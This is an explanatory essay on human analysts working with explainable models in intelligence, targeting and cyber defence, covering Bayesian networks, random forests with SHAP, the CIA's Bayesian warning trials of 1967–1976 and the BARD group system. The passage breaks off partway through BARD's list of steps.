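# Pairing human analysts with explainable models in security analysis

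## How analysts and explainable models are meant to check each other

Security analysis means judging threats from evidence that is incomplete and sometimes deceptive. It includes estimating what a foreign government or armed group is doing and intends to do (intelligence assessment), deciding whether a person, vehicle or building is a lawful and worthwhile target (military targeting), and deciding whether activity on a computer network is an intrusion (cyber defence). Organisations in all three fields pair their analysts with statistical models. This is generally called hybrid decision-making, in which a person and a model both contribute to one judgement under a stated rule for who decides. A model is called explainable if people can inspect the reasons behind its output. The hope is that an analyst and an explainable model will correct each other's mistakes.

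Missing a real threat and acting on a false one can both do serious harm. Israeli military intelligence thought an Egyptian and Syrian attack was unlikely until the day it came, in October 1973. In May 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Losses are more routine in cyber defence. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 IBM estimate that the average data breach costs $4.88 million.

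Analysts are paired with explainable models because the two have different weaknesses. People reason badly with probabilities. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) lists overconfidence, relying too heavily on the first piece of information, and neglecting how common something was to begin with. A model does the arithmetic consistently, but only on the data it has. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to account for it, and some judges may not know it is missing.

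A pairing can also do harm if the checking is only nominal. In *To Know What You Do Not Know*, a survey of threat intelligence (the study of who is attacking computer systems, and how), van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues (2024) describe a "false sense of validation," in which people who believe a human is overseeing an automated system act on less information, and what they have is incomplete.

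### A Bayesian network with two causes

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, used to compute how evidence about one variable changes the probabilities of the others. The arrows usually run from cause to effect and cannot form a loop. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it.

Suppose a company's server sends an unusually large amount of data to an outside address one night. An intruder may be copying files, or the IT staff may be running one of their irregular backups. The network has three variables, with arrows from "intruder" and "backup" to "large transfer". Say an intruder is active on 2% of nights and a backup runs on 10%, independently of each other. The probability of a large transfer is 100% if both happen, 90% if only one does, and 1% if neither does. Over 10,000 nights, those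 figures work out as follows.

| Situation | Nights | Nights with a large transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder and backup | 20 | 20 |
| Intruder only | 180 | 162 |
| Backup only | 980 | 882 |
| Neither | 8,820 | 88 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,152 |

Before anyone looks at the traffic, the probability of an intruder is 2%. Once the analyst has seen the transfer, only the nights in the right-hand column matter. An intruder was active on 182 of those 1,152 nights, so the probability rises to 16%. The IT staff then confirm that a backup ran, which leaves 902 nights, 20 of them with an intruder, and the probability drops back to about 2%. If the staff had reported that there was no backup, the probability would have risen to 65%.

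The drop is an example of "explaining away". Confirming one cause of an observation lowers the probability of the other, even though the two causes are unrelated. Nicholson and colleagues count it among the patterns that people find hard to handle unaided. In their own training problem, an Olympic swimmer is tested for banned drugs, which about 1% of swimmers take. A positive test raises the probability that she took them to 32.41%, and a second positive test raises it to 95.79%. Her doctor then confirms that she was taking a permitted medicine that can trigger the test, and the probability falls to 49.24%, below the 98% threshold for a ban in the problem.

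A reader can dispute a network like this piece by piece. An analyst may know that backups run on 20% of nights rather than 10%, and can change the number. More seriously, the diagram has no arrow between "backup" and "intruder". A careful thief might wait for a backup night so that the stolen files leave unnoticed among the rest, and in that case the backup no longer clears the transfer of suspicion. The software will not discover this for itself. Its calculations are correct for the arrows and tables that people give it, which is why the human half of the pairing matters. (CIA analysts did a simpler kind of updating from 1967, without the diagram, using Bayes' rule in its odds form.)

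### A random forest and its vote

A random forest is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, and it combines the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of tests. Each test checks one feature, or recorded property, of the case, such as the time of a login, and sends the case down one of two branches until it reaches a class. Breiman (2001), the statistician who named random forests, described growing 50 or 100 trees, running the new case through each of them, and choosing the class with the most votes. The algorithm trains each tree on its own random sample of the data and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each branching point. The trees therefore make different mistakes, many of which cancel out in the vote. On a standard test of recognising printed letters, Breiman's single tree was wrong 12.4% of the time and the forest 3.4%. On a set of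 diabetes records, the error rate fell only slightly, from 25.3% to 24.2%.

For example, an employee might mistype a password once, then log in during working hours from a new device in a country where they have never worked. A forest of five very small decision trees might treat this login as follows.

| Tree | Tests | Answers for this login | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New country? If so, new device? | Yes, yes | Hostile |
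| 2 | New country? | Yes | Hostile |
| 3 | New device? If so, outside working hours? | Yes, no | Benign |
| 4 | More than five wrong passwords? If not, new country? | No, yes | Hostile |
| 5 | More than five wrong passwords? | No | Benign |

The forest classifies the login as hostile by three votes to two. An analyst can see why when there are only five trees, but with several hundred, each many levels deep, the analyst sees only the share of votes.

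Feature attribution is meant to fill that gap by scoring how much each input pushed a particular prediction up or down. The best-known method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts with the model's average output over all cases, then reveals the features of the case one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected output. Because the size of the move depends on which features came before, the calculation repeats this for every possible order and takes the average. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, found a way to compute the scores exactly for tree-based models, where earlier methods had to estimate them by sampling.

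This example assumes that 10% of logins come from a new country, 20% come from a new device, 30% occur outside working hours and 10% follow more than five wrong passwords, and that these features are independent. On average, 9.4% of the votes from the five trees above are then hostile. For this login, the new country adds 45.9 percentage points and the new device adds 11.2, while being within working hours subtracts 3.6 and the low number of wrong passwords subtracts 2.9. Adding these SHAP scores to the average gives 60%, or three votes in five. The average plus the SHAP scores always equals the model's output.

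The analyst now knows that the result depends mostly on the country, and can look for a travel booking. If the employee is at a conference there, the alarm is probably false. The score shows only that the forest relied on the country, not whether a new country is a good reason for suspicion. Each feature also gets its own score, so the separate scores for country and device don't show that tree 1 needs both together.

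### Whether a forest is explainable

People who call random forests explainable usually have attributions of this kind in mind. Others reserve the word for models that a person can read directly. Breiman applied that stricter standard when he graded his own methods. He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. In the late 1970s, he had shown a group of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials. The judges could see that one branch split off "District N", which was slower than the rest, and they could not have learned this from a forest. On the way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another that he had always known the people there were dragging their feet.

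In cyber defence, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University takes the strict view. Its article *Cyber-Informed Machine Learning* classes random forests and neural networks as "black box" models and single decision trees as "white box" ones. It advises designers to choose the readable model when the complex one is only slightly better, and cites a survey in which decision trees often did about as well as neural networks on cybersecurity benchmarks. The article adds that even white-box models can become unreadable when they are very large. That surely applies to a Bayesian network with several hundred variables.

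Rudin has made the best-known case against explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. If it is wrong in one case in ten, it is hard to trust in any of them. It may even match the model's predictions while misdescribing how the model makes them. For example, an explanation of a model that predicts reoffending could reproduce its predictions by using race, although the model itself used only age and criminal record, which are correlated with race. A separate explanation also means there are two models to repair when something goes wrong.

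Rudin also denies that making a model readable reduces its accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms compared differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the results exposed faults in the data, and fixing those improved the predictions much more. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives a theoretical reason. Breiman had observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Where outcomes are noisy, so that identical cases can end differently, there are many such models, and at least one of them is probably simple. The argument is weaker where the input almost completely determines the right answer, as in recognising a chair in a photograph. A simple model therefore seems to have a good chance of matching complex ones at forecasting a war, and perhaps less of a chance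 at recognising known malware.

The complaint about inaccurate stand-ins does not apply in its original form to SHAP on a random forest, because Lundberg's method computes its scores from the trees themselves. But an exact calculation can still mislead. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows this with a tree of two yes-or-no features. If feature 1 is "yes", the output is 1 regardless of feature 2. If feature 1 is "no", the output is 1.5 when feature 2 is "yes" and −0.5 when it is "no". For a case with "yes" on both, feature 1 settles the output alone, yet its SHAP score is zero. Revealing it first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, revealing it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel. Feature 2, which made no difference to this case, scores 0.25, so an analyst who went by the scores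 would check feature 2 instead of feature 1. The example is artificial and is not evidence of how often real forests produce such scores, but it shows that a score of zero does not prove a feature did not matter.

Defenders of after-the-fact explanations answer that an explanation can be useful without exactly reproducing the model's reasoning. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that we rely on human experts even though they too give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement. They cite a study in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it, and in which experts became more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that human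 experts are also prone to confirmation bias, reading evidence as support for what they already believe, and that the remedy is to test explanations systematically, as the sciences do with expert judgement.

The same article by Hatherley and colleagues also reports studies with contrary results. In one, explanations sometimes made people more dependent on the machine, and in another, teams did worse with explanations than without. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley-based explanations covering 3,735 instances of people working with a model, found that the standard numerical scores poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt in deciding, so a designer cannot rely on those scores to settle whether explanations help. Rudin is right that a forest with attributions gives the analyst less to examine than a single tree does, but only experiments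 on people can show whether the analyst catches more errors with the tree.

### From a visible reason to a corrected error

The claim behind pairing analysts with explainable models is really a chain of four claims:

1. The analyst understands the reason for the model's output.
2. When the reason is bad, the analyst sees that it is bad.
3. The analyst then overrules the model.
4. The analyst does not overrule good advice as often.

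Researchers who study people working with AI call the result "appropriate reliance". In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on it. The definition they adopt is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and the willingness to act on the difference. They stress that this is different from trust. A person may wrongly trust a system, or distrust it and still have to use it.

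Any of these steps can fail. Understanding may fail for reasons particular to security work, since analysts often have to build on findings whose underlying data they are not allowed to see, as van Gerwen and colleagues note. People can also fail to recognise a bad reason even when it is on the screen. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from a system that assessed both the photographs and the written specifications. Some participants saw the two assessments separately. They followed the advice more when the assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. Seeing the assessments disagree made no difference. An intelligence analyst who finds that two of a model's indicators agree is in much the same position, though the study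 did not test analysts. Other laboratory experiments have tested people on models simple enough to read in full.

People can also notice an error without changing their decision. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the output of three language-model agents that rate teaching videos. They marked as wrong 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and 10% of the correct outputs. Yet they changed their own ratings nearly as often when the output was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). This is partly because experts whose own ratings were sound had no reason to change them when the agents erred. Still, counting the errors that experts notice doesn't show how many decisions they correct.

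Accuracy cannot replace it either. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and two analysts each get 65 right alone. Both analysts then work with the model.

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 cases), analyst accepts | 74 | 64 |
| Model right, analyst overrules | 6 | 16 |
| Model wrong (20 cases), analyst overrules | 5 | 15 |
| Model wrong, analyst accepts | 15 | 5 |
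| Correct final answers | 79 | 79 |
| Error detection rate | 25% | 75% |

Both analysts went from 65 correct answers to 79, but nearly all of Analyst A's improvement came from going along with a model that is usually right, and A let through 15 of the model's 20 errors. B caught 15 of the 20 but also rejected 16 pieces of good advice. The error detection rate, in the bottom row, is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the person overrules. It is the most direct measure of whether the human check works, but it should be read with the second row of the table, because someone who overruled everything would score 100%.

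On yes-or-no questions like those in the table, the team's score is the model's score, plus the model errors the analyst catches, minus the correct advice the analyst rejects. A and B both end one point below the model alone, and such results are common. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The formula also explains how their own participants could become more accurate with written explanations without getting better at spotting errors. If the advice is right three times in four, they can raise their accuracy just by following it more often.

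Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or doing nothing because it raised no alert, when the available evidence should have led the person to do otherwise. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice that would have improved the decision. Accepting a machine's error is not always automation bias, since sometimes the analyst had no way to detect the mistake. Recording what people thought before they saw the advice, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does, helps separate people who gave up a right answer because of the advice from those who would have been wrong anyway.

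### Rare events and the measures of a model

The table assumes that the model is wrong in one case out of five and that the analyst looks at every case. Much security work is different because the thing sought is extremely rare. Its share of all the cases examined is called its base rate. *Cyber-Informed Machine Learning* puts the load on a security operations centre, the office that watches an organisation's networks, at about 200,000 alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, the low end of its estimate, checking them all would take 50,000 hours of work a day. Ndichu and colleagues report that in one large centre only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, about 20 of the 200,000 alerts would be real.

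Suppose a model flags 90% of real alerts and only 1% of harmless ones. Given 20 real alerts and 200,000 harmless ones, it flags 18 real alerts and about 2,000 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of real alerts it flags, is 90%, but its precision, the share of flagged alerts that are real, is below 1%. An analyst who dismissed every flag unread would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every attack.

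Researchers often report a model's quality as its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen false one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model just described would have an AUC of about 0.95 or better despite its 2,000 false alarms, because the AUC does not take the base rate into account. A model can also predict accurately but too broadly to be useful. Van Gerwen and colleagues mention a project in Washington, DC, that predicted crimes very accurately, but its hot spots covered the whole downtown pedestrian area, so the police could not use them.

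Low base rates affect the human check too. After a hundred false alarms in a row, dismissing the next alert is a reasonable bet, and the analyst gets little practice at recognising a real one. The two real alerts that the model did not flag never reach the analyst. They come with no attribution, so better explanations cannot help. To find such misses, someone would have to review a sample of the alerts that the model let pass.

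## The CIA's trials of Bayesian warning, 1967 to 1976

Strategic warning is intelligence analysis that estimates whether a major hostile act, such as an attack, is coming. Between 1967 and 1976, the CIA tried using Bayes' rule for this, first on past crises and then on live ones. The model was the simplest kind of Bayesian network, with one variable for the hypothesis (attack or no attack) and an arrow from it to each item of evidence. People supplied every number, so the results are relevant to networks that experts fill in by hand, but hardly relevant to random forests, which learn from data.

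### Analysts judge the evidence and a machine adds it up

The idea came from Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, who thought people could judge what a single piece of evidence meant but were bad at combining many pieces. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) describes an experiment in which people drew poker chips from a bag that held either mostly blue or mostly red ones. After drawing 25 more blue chips than red, they put the probability that the bag was mostly blue at only 80 to 90%, when it was actually more than 99.99%. Edwards called this conservatism. He proposed that experts judge only how strongly each new item favoured one hypothesis over another, and that a computer combine their judgments. An experienced officer would watch the result and could veto it if it was absurd, though Edwards hoped this would rarely happen.

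Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst, took part in the agency's research on the method. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a paper he gave in 1970, writes the rule as:

R = P × L

P is the prior odds, the odds in favour of a hypothesis before the latest evidence. L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is if that hypothesis is true than if its rival is. R is the revised odds. If a country is twice as likely to move troops to a border when it is planning a war as when it is not, L is 2 and the odds of war double. The computer then uses R as P for the next piece of evidence. After the starting estimate, analysts never have to say how likely war is. Zlotnick hoped this would free them from defending positions they had already taken.

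Schweitzer gives an example from the Middle East in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*. An analyst thinks there is a 0.10 probability that Israel is planning a major offensive against Syria within 30 days. Jerusalem Radio then quotes the Israeli finance minister as saying that the economy is one of war and scarcity, not of peace and prosperity. The analyst puts the probability of such a statement at 0.99 if Israel is planning an attack and 0.80 if it is not.

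| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, P | 0.10 ÷ 0.90 | 0.111 |
| Likelihood ratio, L | 0.99 ÷ 0.80 | 1.24 |
| Revised odds, R | 0.111 × 1.24 | 0.138 |
| Revised probability | 0.138 ÷ 1.138 | 0.12 |

The probability of an attack rises only from 0.10 to 0.12, because a finance minister might well say this even if no attack were planned. But ten independent items of the same strength would raise it to 0.48. This ability to combine weak evidence was the method's main attraction, since most warning evidence is weak.

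Only the ratio matters, and Edwards had found it much easier to estimate than the two probabilities behind it. His team wrote a mock intelligence report about a diplomatic reception where the cake had candied flowers on it. A report that specified candied edelweiss would be less probable under every hypothesis because it is more detailed. But the type of flower has no bearing on war, so that detail cancels out in the ratio.

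Edwards tested the scheme on 34 students, whom his team had trained in the politics of an imaginary world of 1975. They read sequences of 60 reports from radar, satellites and spies, and weighed five possible wars against continued peace. One group gave only likelihood ratios, which a computer multiplied. The other groups kept a running judgement, expressed as odds, as probabilities or as a fair price for insurance against war. When the computer's odds in favour of a war reached 99 to 1, the other groups' odds on the same evidence were typically between 2 to 1 and 5 to 1.

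That shows the computer's totals were more extreme, not that they were more accurate. As Edwards acknowledged, the wars were fictional, so there was no right answer to compare the totals with. In a smaller experiment where he could calculate the right answer, the method came fairly close to it, with errors in both directions. Schum, Goldstein and Southard (1965), in *The Influence of Experience and Input Information Fidelity Upon Posterior Probability Estimation*, had less encouraging results from a simulated military threat. The formula ranked the correct hypothesis first more often than people did, but on average it did not give that hypothesis a significantly higher probability than people did. Their participants also tended to be overconfident, the opposite of what Edwards had found.

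Zlotnick gave CIA readers a simpler account in his 1967 article *A Theorem for Prediction*. He described students whose own likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war but who settled on 2 to 1. The figures match those of Edwards's experiment, but that experiment compared separate groups, so it did not show anyone contradicting their own reading of the evidence.

### Six analysts and a war that did not happen

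In August 1969, after months of clashes on the Sino-Soviet border, several American intelligence officers warned that the USSR would probably attack China within a month. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes how the CIA used the warning to test the Bayesian method on a live problem. On 30 August, six senior analysts from six CIA offices each estimated the probability of an attack in September. They then repeated the estimate every week in two ways.

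In the conventional method, analysts gave a new probability after reading the latest intelligence. In the Bayesian method, each analyst listed the events of the past week that had influenced their opinion, such as the USSR not calling up its reserves. The organisers merged the lists, combining items that overlapped. Each analyst then estimated how probable each event was if the USSR was going to attack, and how probable it was if the USSR was not. They also estimated the probability that each event had happened, because they sometimes disagreed about this. A modified version of Bayes' rule turned these answers into a new probability of war for each analyst, which became the starting point for the following week.

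| Analyst | Probability of attack on 30 August | Bayesian estimates compared with the analyst's intuitive ones |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | Lower |
| B | 0.85 | Higher |
| C | 0.40 | Lower |
| D | 0.25 | Lower |
| E | 0.35 | Lower |
| F | 0.20 | Lower |

There was no attack. For five of the six analysts, the Bayesian estimates had stayed below the intuitive ones all month, so an official who relied on them would have been closer to the truth. For Analyst B, who began by far the most convinced that war was coming, the formula did worse than intuition because it included no way to detect that B was misreading the evidence.

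Beating intuition in five cases out of six is weak evidence for the Bayesian method, because the lower estimate always scores better when the event doesn't happen. Halving every intuitive estimate would have beaten intuition in all six cases. The six results also weren't independent, since all six analysts were judging the same month and largely the same events.

By the method's own arithmetic, a single non-event can prove little. Suppose an analyst intuitively estimated the probability of an attack in a given month at 25% and the formula gave 10%. A month without an attack had a 75% chance if the analyst was right and a 90% chance if the formula was. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 75, or 1.2 in favour of the formula, so the quiet month is about as informative as the finance minister's remark.

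The experiment had other weaknesses. Fisk describes the hypothesis as an attempt to destroy China's nuclear facilities, a nuclear attack on China, and the outbreak of a Sino-Soviet war. If the analysts also understood it differently, some of the gap between 0.20 and 0.85 may have come from how they read the question. The same analysts produced both sets of estimates, so working through the list of events each week may have changed their intuitive estimates too.

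Zlotnick had seen that the testing problem was general. Next week usually looks much like this week, so almost any live test of a warning method ends with the status quo intact. A good method warns of the rare sudden change without constantly raising false alarms. Researchers can't save time by testing it only on the issues that will produce a surprise, because they can't identify those issues in advance. They would need many trials to collect even a few useful cases, and a few would not be enough to compare two methods that each do better some of the time.

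The alternative is to replay an old crisis, as the CIA did in 1967 with the Soviet shipment of nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962, using the evidence available at the time of the crisis. The replay started in January 1962, with odds of 10 to 1 against the USSR's sending strategic missiles. By mid-September the odds had fallen to 3 to 1 against, which supported that month's mistaken official estimate that missiles were unlikely. The odds were even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

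The analysts who chose the likelihood ratios in 1967 already knew the outcome, though they tried to ignore it. The starting odds also strongly affected the result, because the many reports concerned only a few distinct developments. Someone starting at 3 to 1 against, rather than 10 to 1, would have passed even odds by mid-September on the same evidence. Zlotnick recommended running the calculation several times with different figures and treating a surprising result as a reason to think again.

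Fisk's case for the method rested on the record it kept of analysts' judgments, not on its forecasts. Before the experiment, analysts who disagreed about the risk of war would accuse each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could settle the matter because there was no record of who had considered what. The weekly figures provided one. They showed, for example, that Analyst B thought the September visit to Peking by the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had no bearing on the chance of war, while Analyst E took it as a strong sign that there would be none. Fisk called this "a kind of accounting system for intelligence analysis." A supervisor could not tell from the figures which analyst was right about Kosygin, but could see exactly what to ask them. The evidence that the method improved discussion is mostly the participants' own testimony. Analyst E wrote that it exposed people to lines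 of analysis of which they were "dimly if at all aware."

### Four kinds of difficult evidence

Zlotnick is franker than most advocates about what went wrong in the trials. His paper describes four problems, and he adds that conventional analysis has all of them too.

Evidence goes out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed them should have given the assurances less weight as the months passed, since governments change their minds. But once a computer has multiplied an item into the odds, the item keeps its full weight, so someone has to review the old evidence and decide what still counts.

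Some evidence influences the enemy's decision instead of resulting from it. In 1962, President Kennedy warned several times that the United States would take a grave view of strategic missiles in Cuba. He hoped the warnings would deter the Soviets, which should lower the odds that missiles were on their way. But an analyst applying Bayes' rule mechanically would raise the odds, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were coming. Zlotnick proposed asking the analyst what the odds would be now if they had been even before the warning, and using the answer as the likelihood ratio. This requires the analyst to judge the hypothesis directly, which the method was supposed to avoid. In a full Bayesian network, the arrow would run from the warning to the Soviet decision.

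Items of evidence can also depend on one another. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. "No invasion" could mean that the large country is applying pressure short of war or that it is doing nothing much. Suppose the troop movement has a probability of 0.90 if an invasion is coming, 0.80 if the aim is pressure, and 0.05 otherwise. How strongly a report of the movement supports invasion then depends on what the analyst has already seen.

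| | Before any threats | After weeks of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "no invasion" that is pressure | 20% | 95% |
| Probability of troop movement if no invasion | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Likelihood ratio in favour of invasion | 4.5 | 1.2 |

After weeks of threats, the analyst already assumes that the large country is at least applying pressure, and troops at the border fit that explanation almost as well as they fit an invasion. The troops therefore hardly change the odds, just when a warning would be most useful. Zlotnick thought experienced analysts would recognise this pattern from cases where the evidence looked conclusive only in hindsight. Modern software for the same task, such as BARD, a system for building Bayesian networks in groups, can explicitly represent how the weight of one piece of evidence depends on another.

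The last problem, and in Zlotnick's view perhaps the hardest, is evidence that may be false. In the Cuban replay, each item had a reliability rating between 0 and 1, which was used as an exponent to weaken its likelihood ratio. One source quoted a Cuban, possibly Che Guevara, as saying that Cuba would soon be the "buckle" in a belt of bases. The item got a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.5, which gives an effective ratio of about 1.2. This method works if the rating depends only on the source's record. In practice, analysts doubted the refugees who reported missiles near Havana because they doubted that the USSR would send any. Their existing belief determined the weight of the evidence against it, and no formula can correct for that. For such reports, Zlotnick advised ignoring whether they were true and asking only how much more likely they were to appear if missiles were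 coming than if they were not.

### Vietnam, the Sino-Soviet border and the Middle East

From late 1973, the CIA's Office of Political Research used the method in regular reports on three current questions. The first was whether North Vietnam would launch a major offensive in the South during the 1974 dry season. The second, from the summer of 1974, was the risk of war between the USSR and China. The third, from autumn 1974 to June 1976, was the risk of war between Israel and its neighbours.

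Schweitzer writes that analysts sent in whatever evidence they thought relevant, a coordinator merged it into one list, and each analyst rated every item independently. The published report contained the evidence and a graph of the resulting probabilities, with little text. Readers could see the range of opinion and form their own view of the evidence.

None of the attacks in question happened while the reports were being produced. Schweitzer says the studies "successfully predicted non-events," and that the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" sooner than the analysts' intuition did. He also accepts that the method's predictive value would be unknown until an attack occurred during one of these exercises. The CIA (1974) reached the same conclusion about the Vietnam series in an internal critique that August. The weekly reports had stopped in June, and the offensive that brought down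 South Vietnam came the following year.

The critique is more informative about how the analysts reacted to the formula. Several complained early on that it gave lower probabilities than they were comfortable with. Their own judgement lagged behind it by a week or two, and then most of them became comfortable with the lower figures. The CIA took this as a sign that the method had overcome their reluctance to change their minds. It could equally mean that they had got used to the formula's figures and adopted them. The two explanations would look the same unless the formula turned out to be badly wrong, and this series provided no occasion for that.

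Some analysts also resisted by adjusting their likelihood ratios to bring their line on the graph back when they disliked where it was heading. Schweitzer says this was rare but happened in the early studies, which identified each analyst's Bayesian line by name. Edwards had seen a milder form of this in a laboratory experiment with only 11 participants. When he showed them the running total as they worked, they gave less extreme likelihood ratios, apparently because they were partly steering the total towards a figure they found reasonable.

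An analyst who can see the model's total may notice that it is absurd, but may also quietly change the inputs until the total agrees with what they already thought, and then the model is no longer a check on their judgment. Edwards preferred to hide the total from the people rating the evidence and leave the veto to someone else. Schweitzer's remedy was to make the Bayesian lines anonymous and add a separate chart where analysts could give their hunches under their own names. He reports that this almost entirely solved the problem. However, many readers of the Vietnam reports had wanted names because they thought names made analysts more careful.

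Schweitzer had other reservations. The method was too slow for a crisis, as each report was at least three days old when it reached its readers. It needed a steady flow of evidence, and it suited only questions with a few distinct answers. The Middle East series had four possible answers: no major hostilities, a Syrian attack on Israel, an Israeli attack on an Arab state, and an Egyptian withdrawal from the disengagement agreement. In June 1976, Syria sent its army into Lebanon, which was not one of the four.

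Quiet weeks were also a problem, because intelligence reports record what happens and rarely what does not. The CIA found that analysts with nothing to rate were "frozen" at the previous week's figure, even if the lack of reports had changed their minds. Schweitzer partly solved this by adding an item for analysts to rate: how likely it was, under each hypothesis, that only these events would occur. He dealt with ageing evidence by periodically dropping old items and recalculating. He also warned against entering a probability of zero, because no later evidence can then raise it. Some analysts had a poor feel for probabilities and needed constant retraining.

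### What policymakers did with the numbers

*Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, Marchio's history of analytic methods in the 1970s, recounts that Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, regarded policymaking as a series of complicated bets and asked for intelligence that gave him the odds. He read the experimental papers written for him and found them interesting, "though still in very elementary style." The methods never became routine. At an internal CIA session in August 1976, participants concluded that many of the new techniques were little more than "showpieces."

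Some readers welcomed numerical probabilities. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a 1976 trial in which the Defense Intelligence Agency added percentages to its judgements. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied approved. The practice seems to have faded after the officials who pushed for it left.

An experiment in Israel shows in more detail what policymakers did with such figures. Early in 1975, Kissinger, by then secretary of state, was trying to broker an agreement between Israel and Egypt, and the CIA was predicting dire consequences if he failed. Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, was sceptical and wanted his own assessment. *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975* (Lanir and Kahneman, 2006) describes the one he received. Zvi Lanir ran a new research centre in the foreign ministry, and Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist who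 studied errors of judgement. They borrowed from decision analysis, which compares options by the probability and value of their possible outcomes. They supplied only the probabilities, without Bayesian updating, and left the values to the politicians.

Interviewers asked 19 intelligence analysts, academics and foreign ministry staff about 22 events that might worry an Israeli leader, such as all-out war with Syria or a change of regime in Jordan. The experts estimated the probability of each event by the end of 1975 if the talks succeeded and if they failed, taking into account who got the blame for the failure. The resulting report, under 2,000 words long, gave average probabilities and brief arguments for the events. Its main finding was that failure would make war more likely.

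Neither of its main readers took much interest in the figures. When the ministry's director-general was told how much failure would raise the probability of war with Syria, he replied, "10 percent increase? That is a small difference." A decision analyst would consider an extra one-in-ten chance of all-out war enormous. Allon politely called the probabilities "interesting," but found it unusually helpful that a few of the judgements and arguments had surprised him and made him think harder. Kahneman lost much of his faith in decision analysis as a result, though he still preferred the short format to the usual intelligence essay.

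The officials may have been wise not to rely on the numbers. When Lanir and Kahneman reread the report about thirty years later, they found its central judgements inconsistent. The experts had said that failure of the talks would make war more likely but would not affect the chance of a regime falling in Jordan or Saudi Arabia. War would have put those regimes at greater risk, so failure had to raise that chance too. The experts had apparently answered the easier question of whether failed talks would directly bring down a king. A Bayesian network with an arrow from the talks to war and another from war to regime change would have accounted for the indirect effect automatically.

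This is awkward for Edwards's division of labour, which relies on people to estimate probabilities under an assumption. The parallel is imperfect, because the Israeli experts were estimating future events and the CIA's analysts were estimating how well evidence fitted a hypothesis. Still, the contradiction was visible in a very short report that included its reasoning. Lanir and Kahneman do not mention any reader who spotted it, and they had missed it themselves.

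## BARD, a system for building Bayesian networks in groups

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found neither weapons stockpiles nor a nuclear programme. Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, cite those reports as an example of the kind of failure that led IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, to look for more methodical ways of reasoning. Its CREATE programme (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) paid four university teams to develop software that helps groups analyse evidence and explain their conclusions.

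One of the four, led from Monash University in Melbourne, built BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi). It combines Bayesian networks with the Delphi method, in which people answer a question alone and anonymously, see what the others answered, and then revise their answers. The CIA's warning reports of the 1970s had already combined Bayes' rule with ratings that analysts made independently and, eventually, anonymously. But those analysts only rated evidence against a fixed list of hypotheses, while BARD's users draw the whole network.

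### From a private draft to a written report

A BARD group has several analysts, who work under pseudonyms, and a facilitator, who keeps them moving and assembles the group's answer. Nicholson and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Analysts list the hypotheses and the main evidence, with reasons for including each.
2. They turn these into variables and define the possible states of each one.
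3. They draw arrows between the variables.
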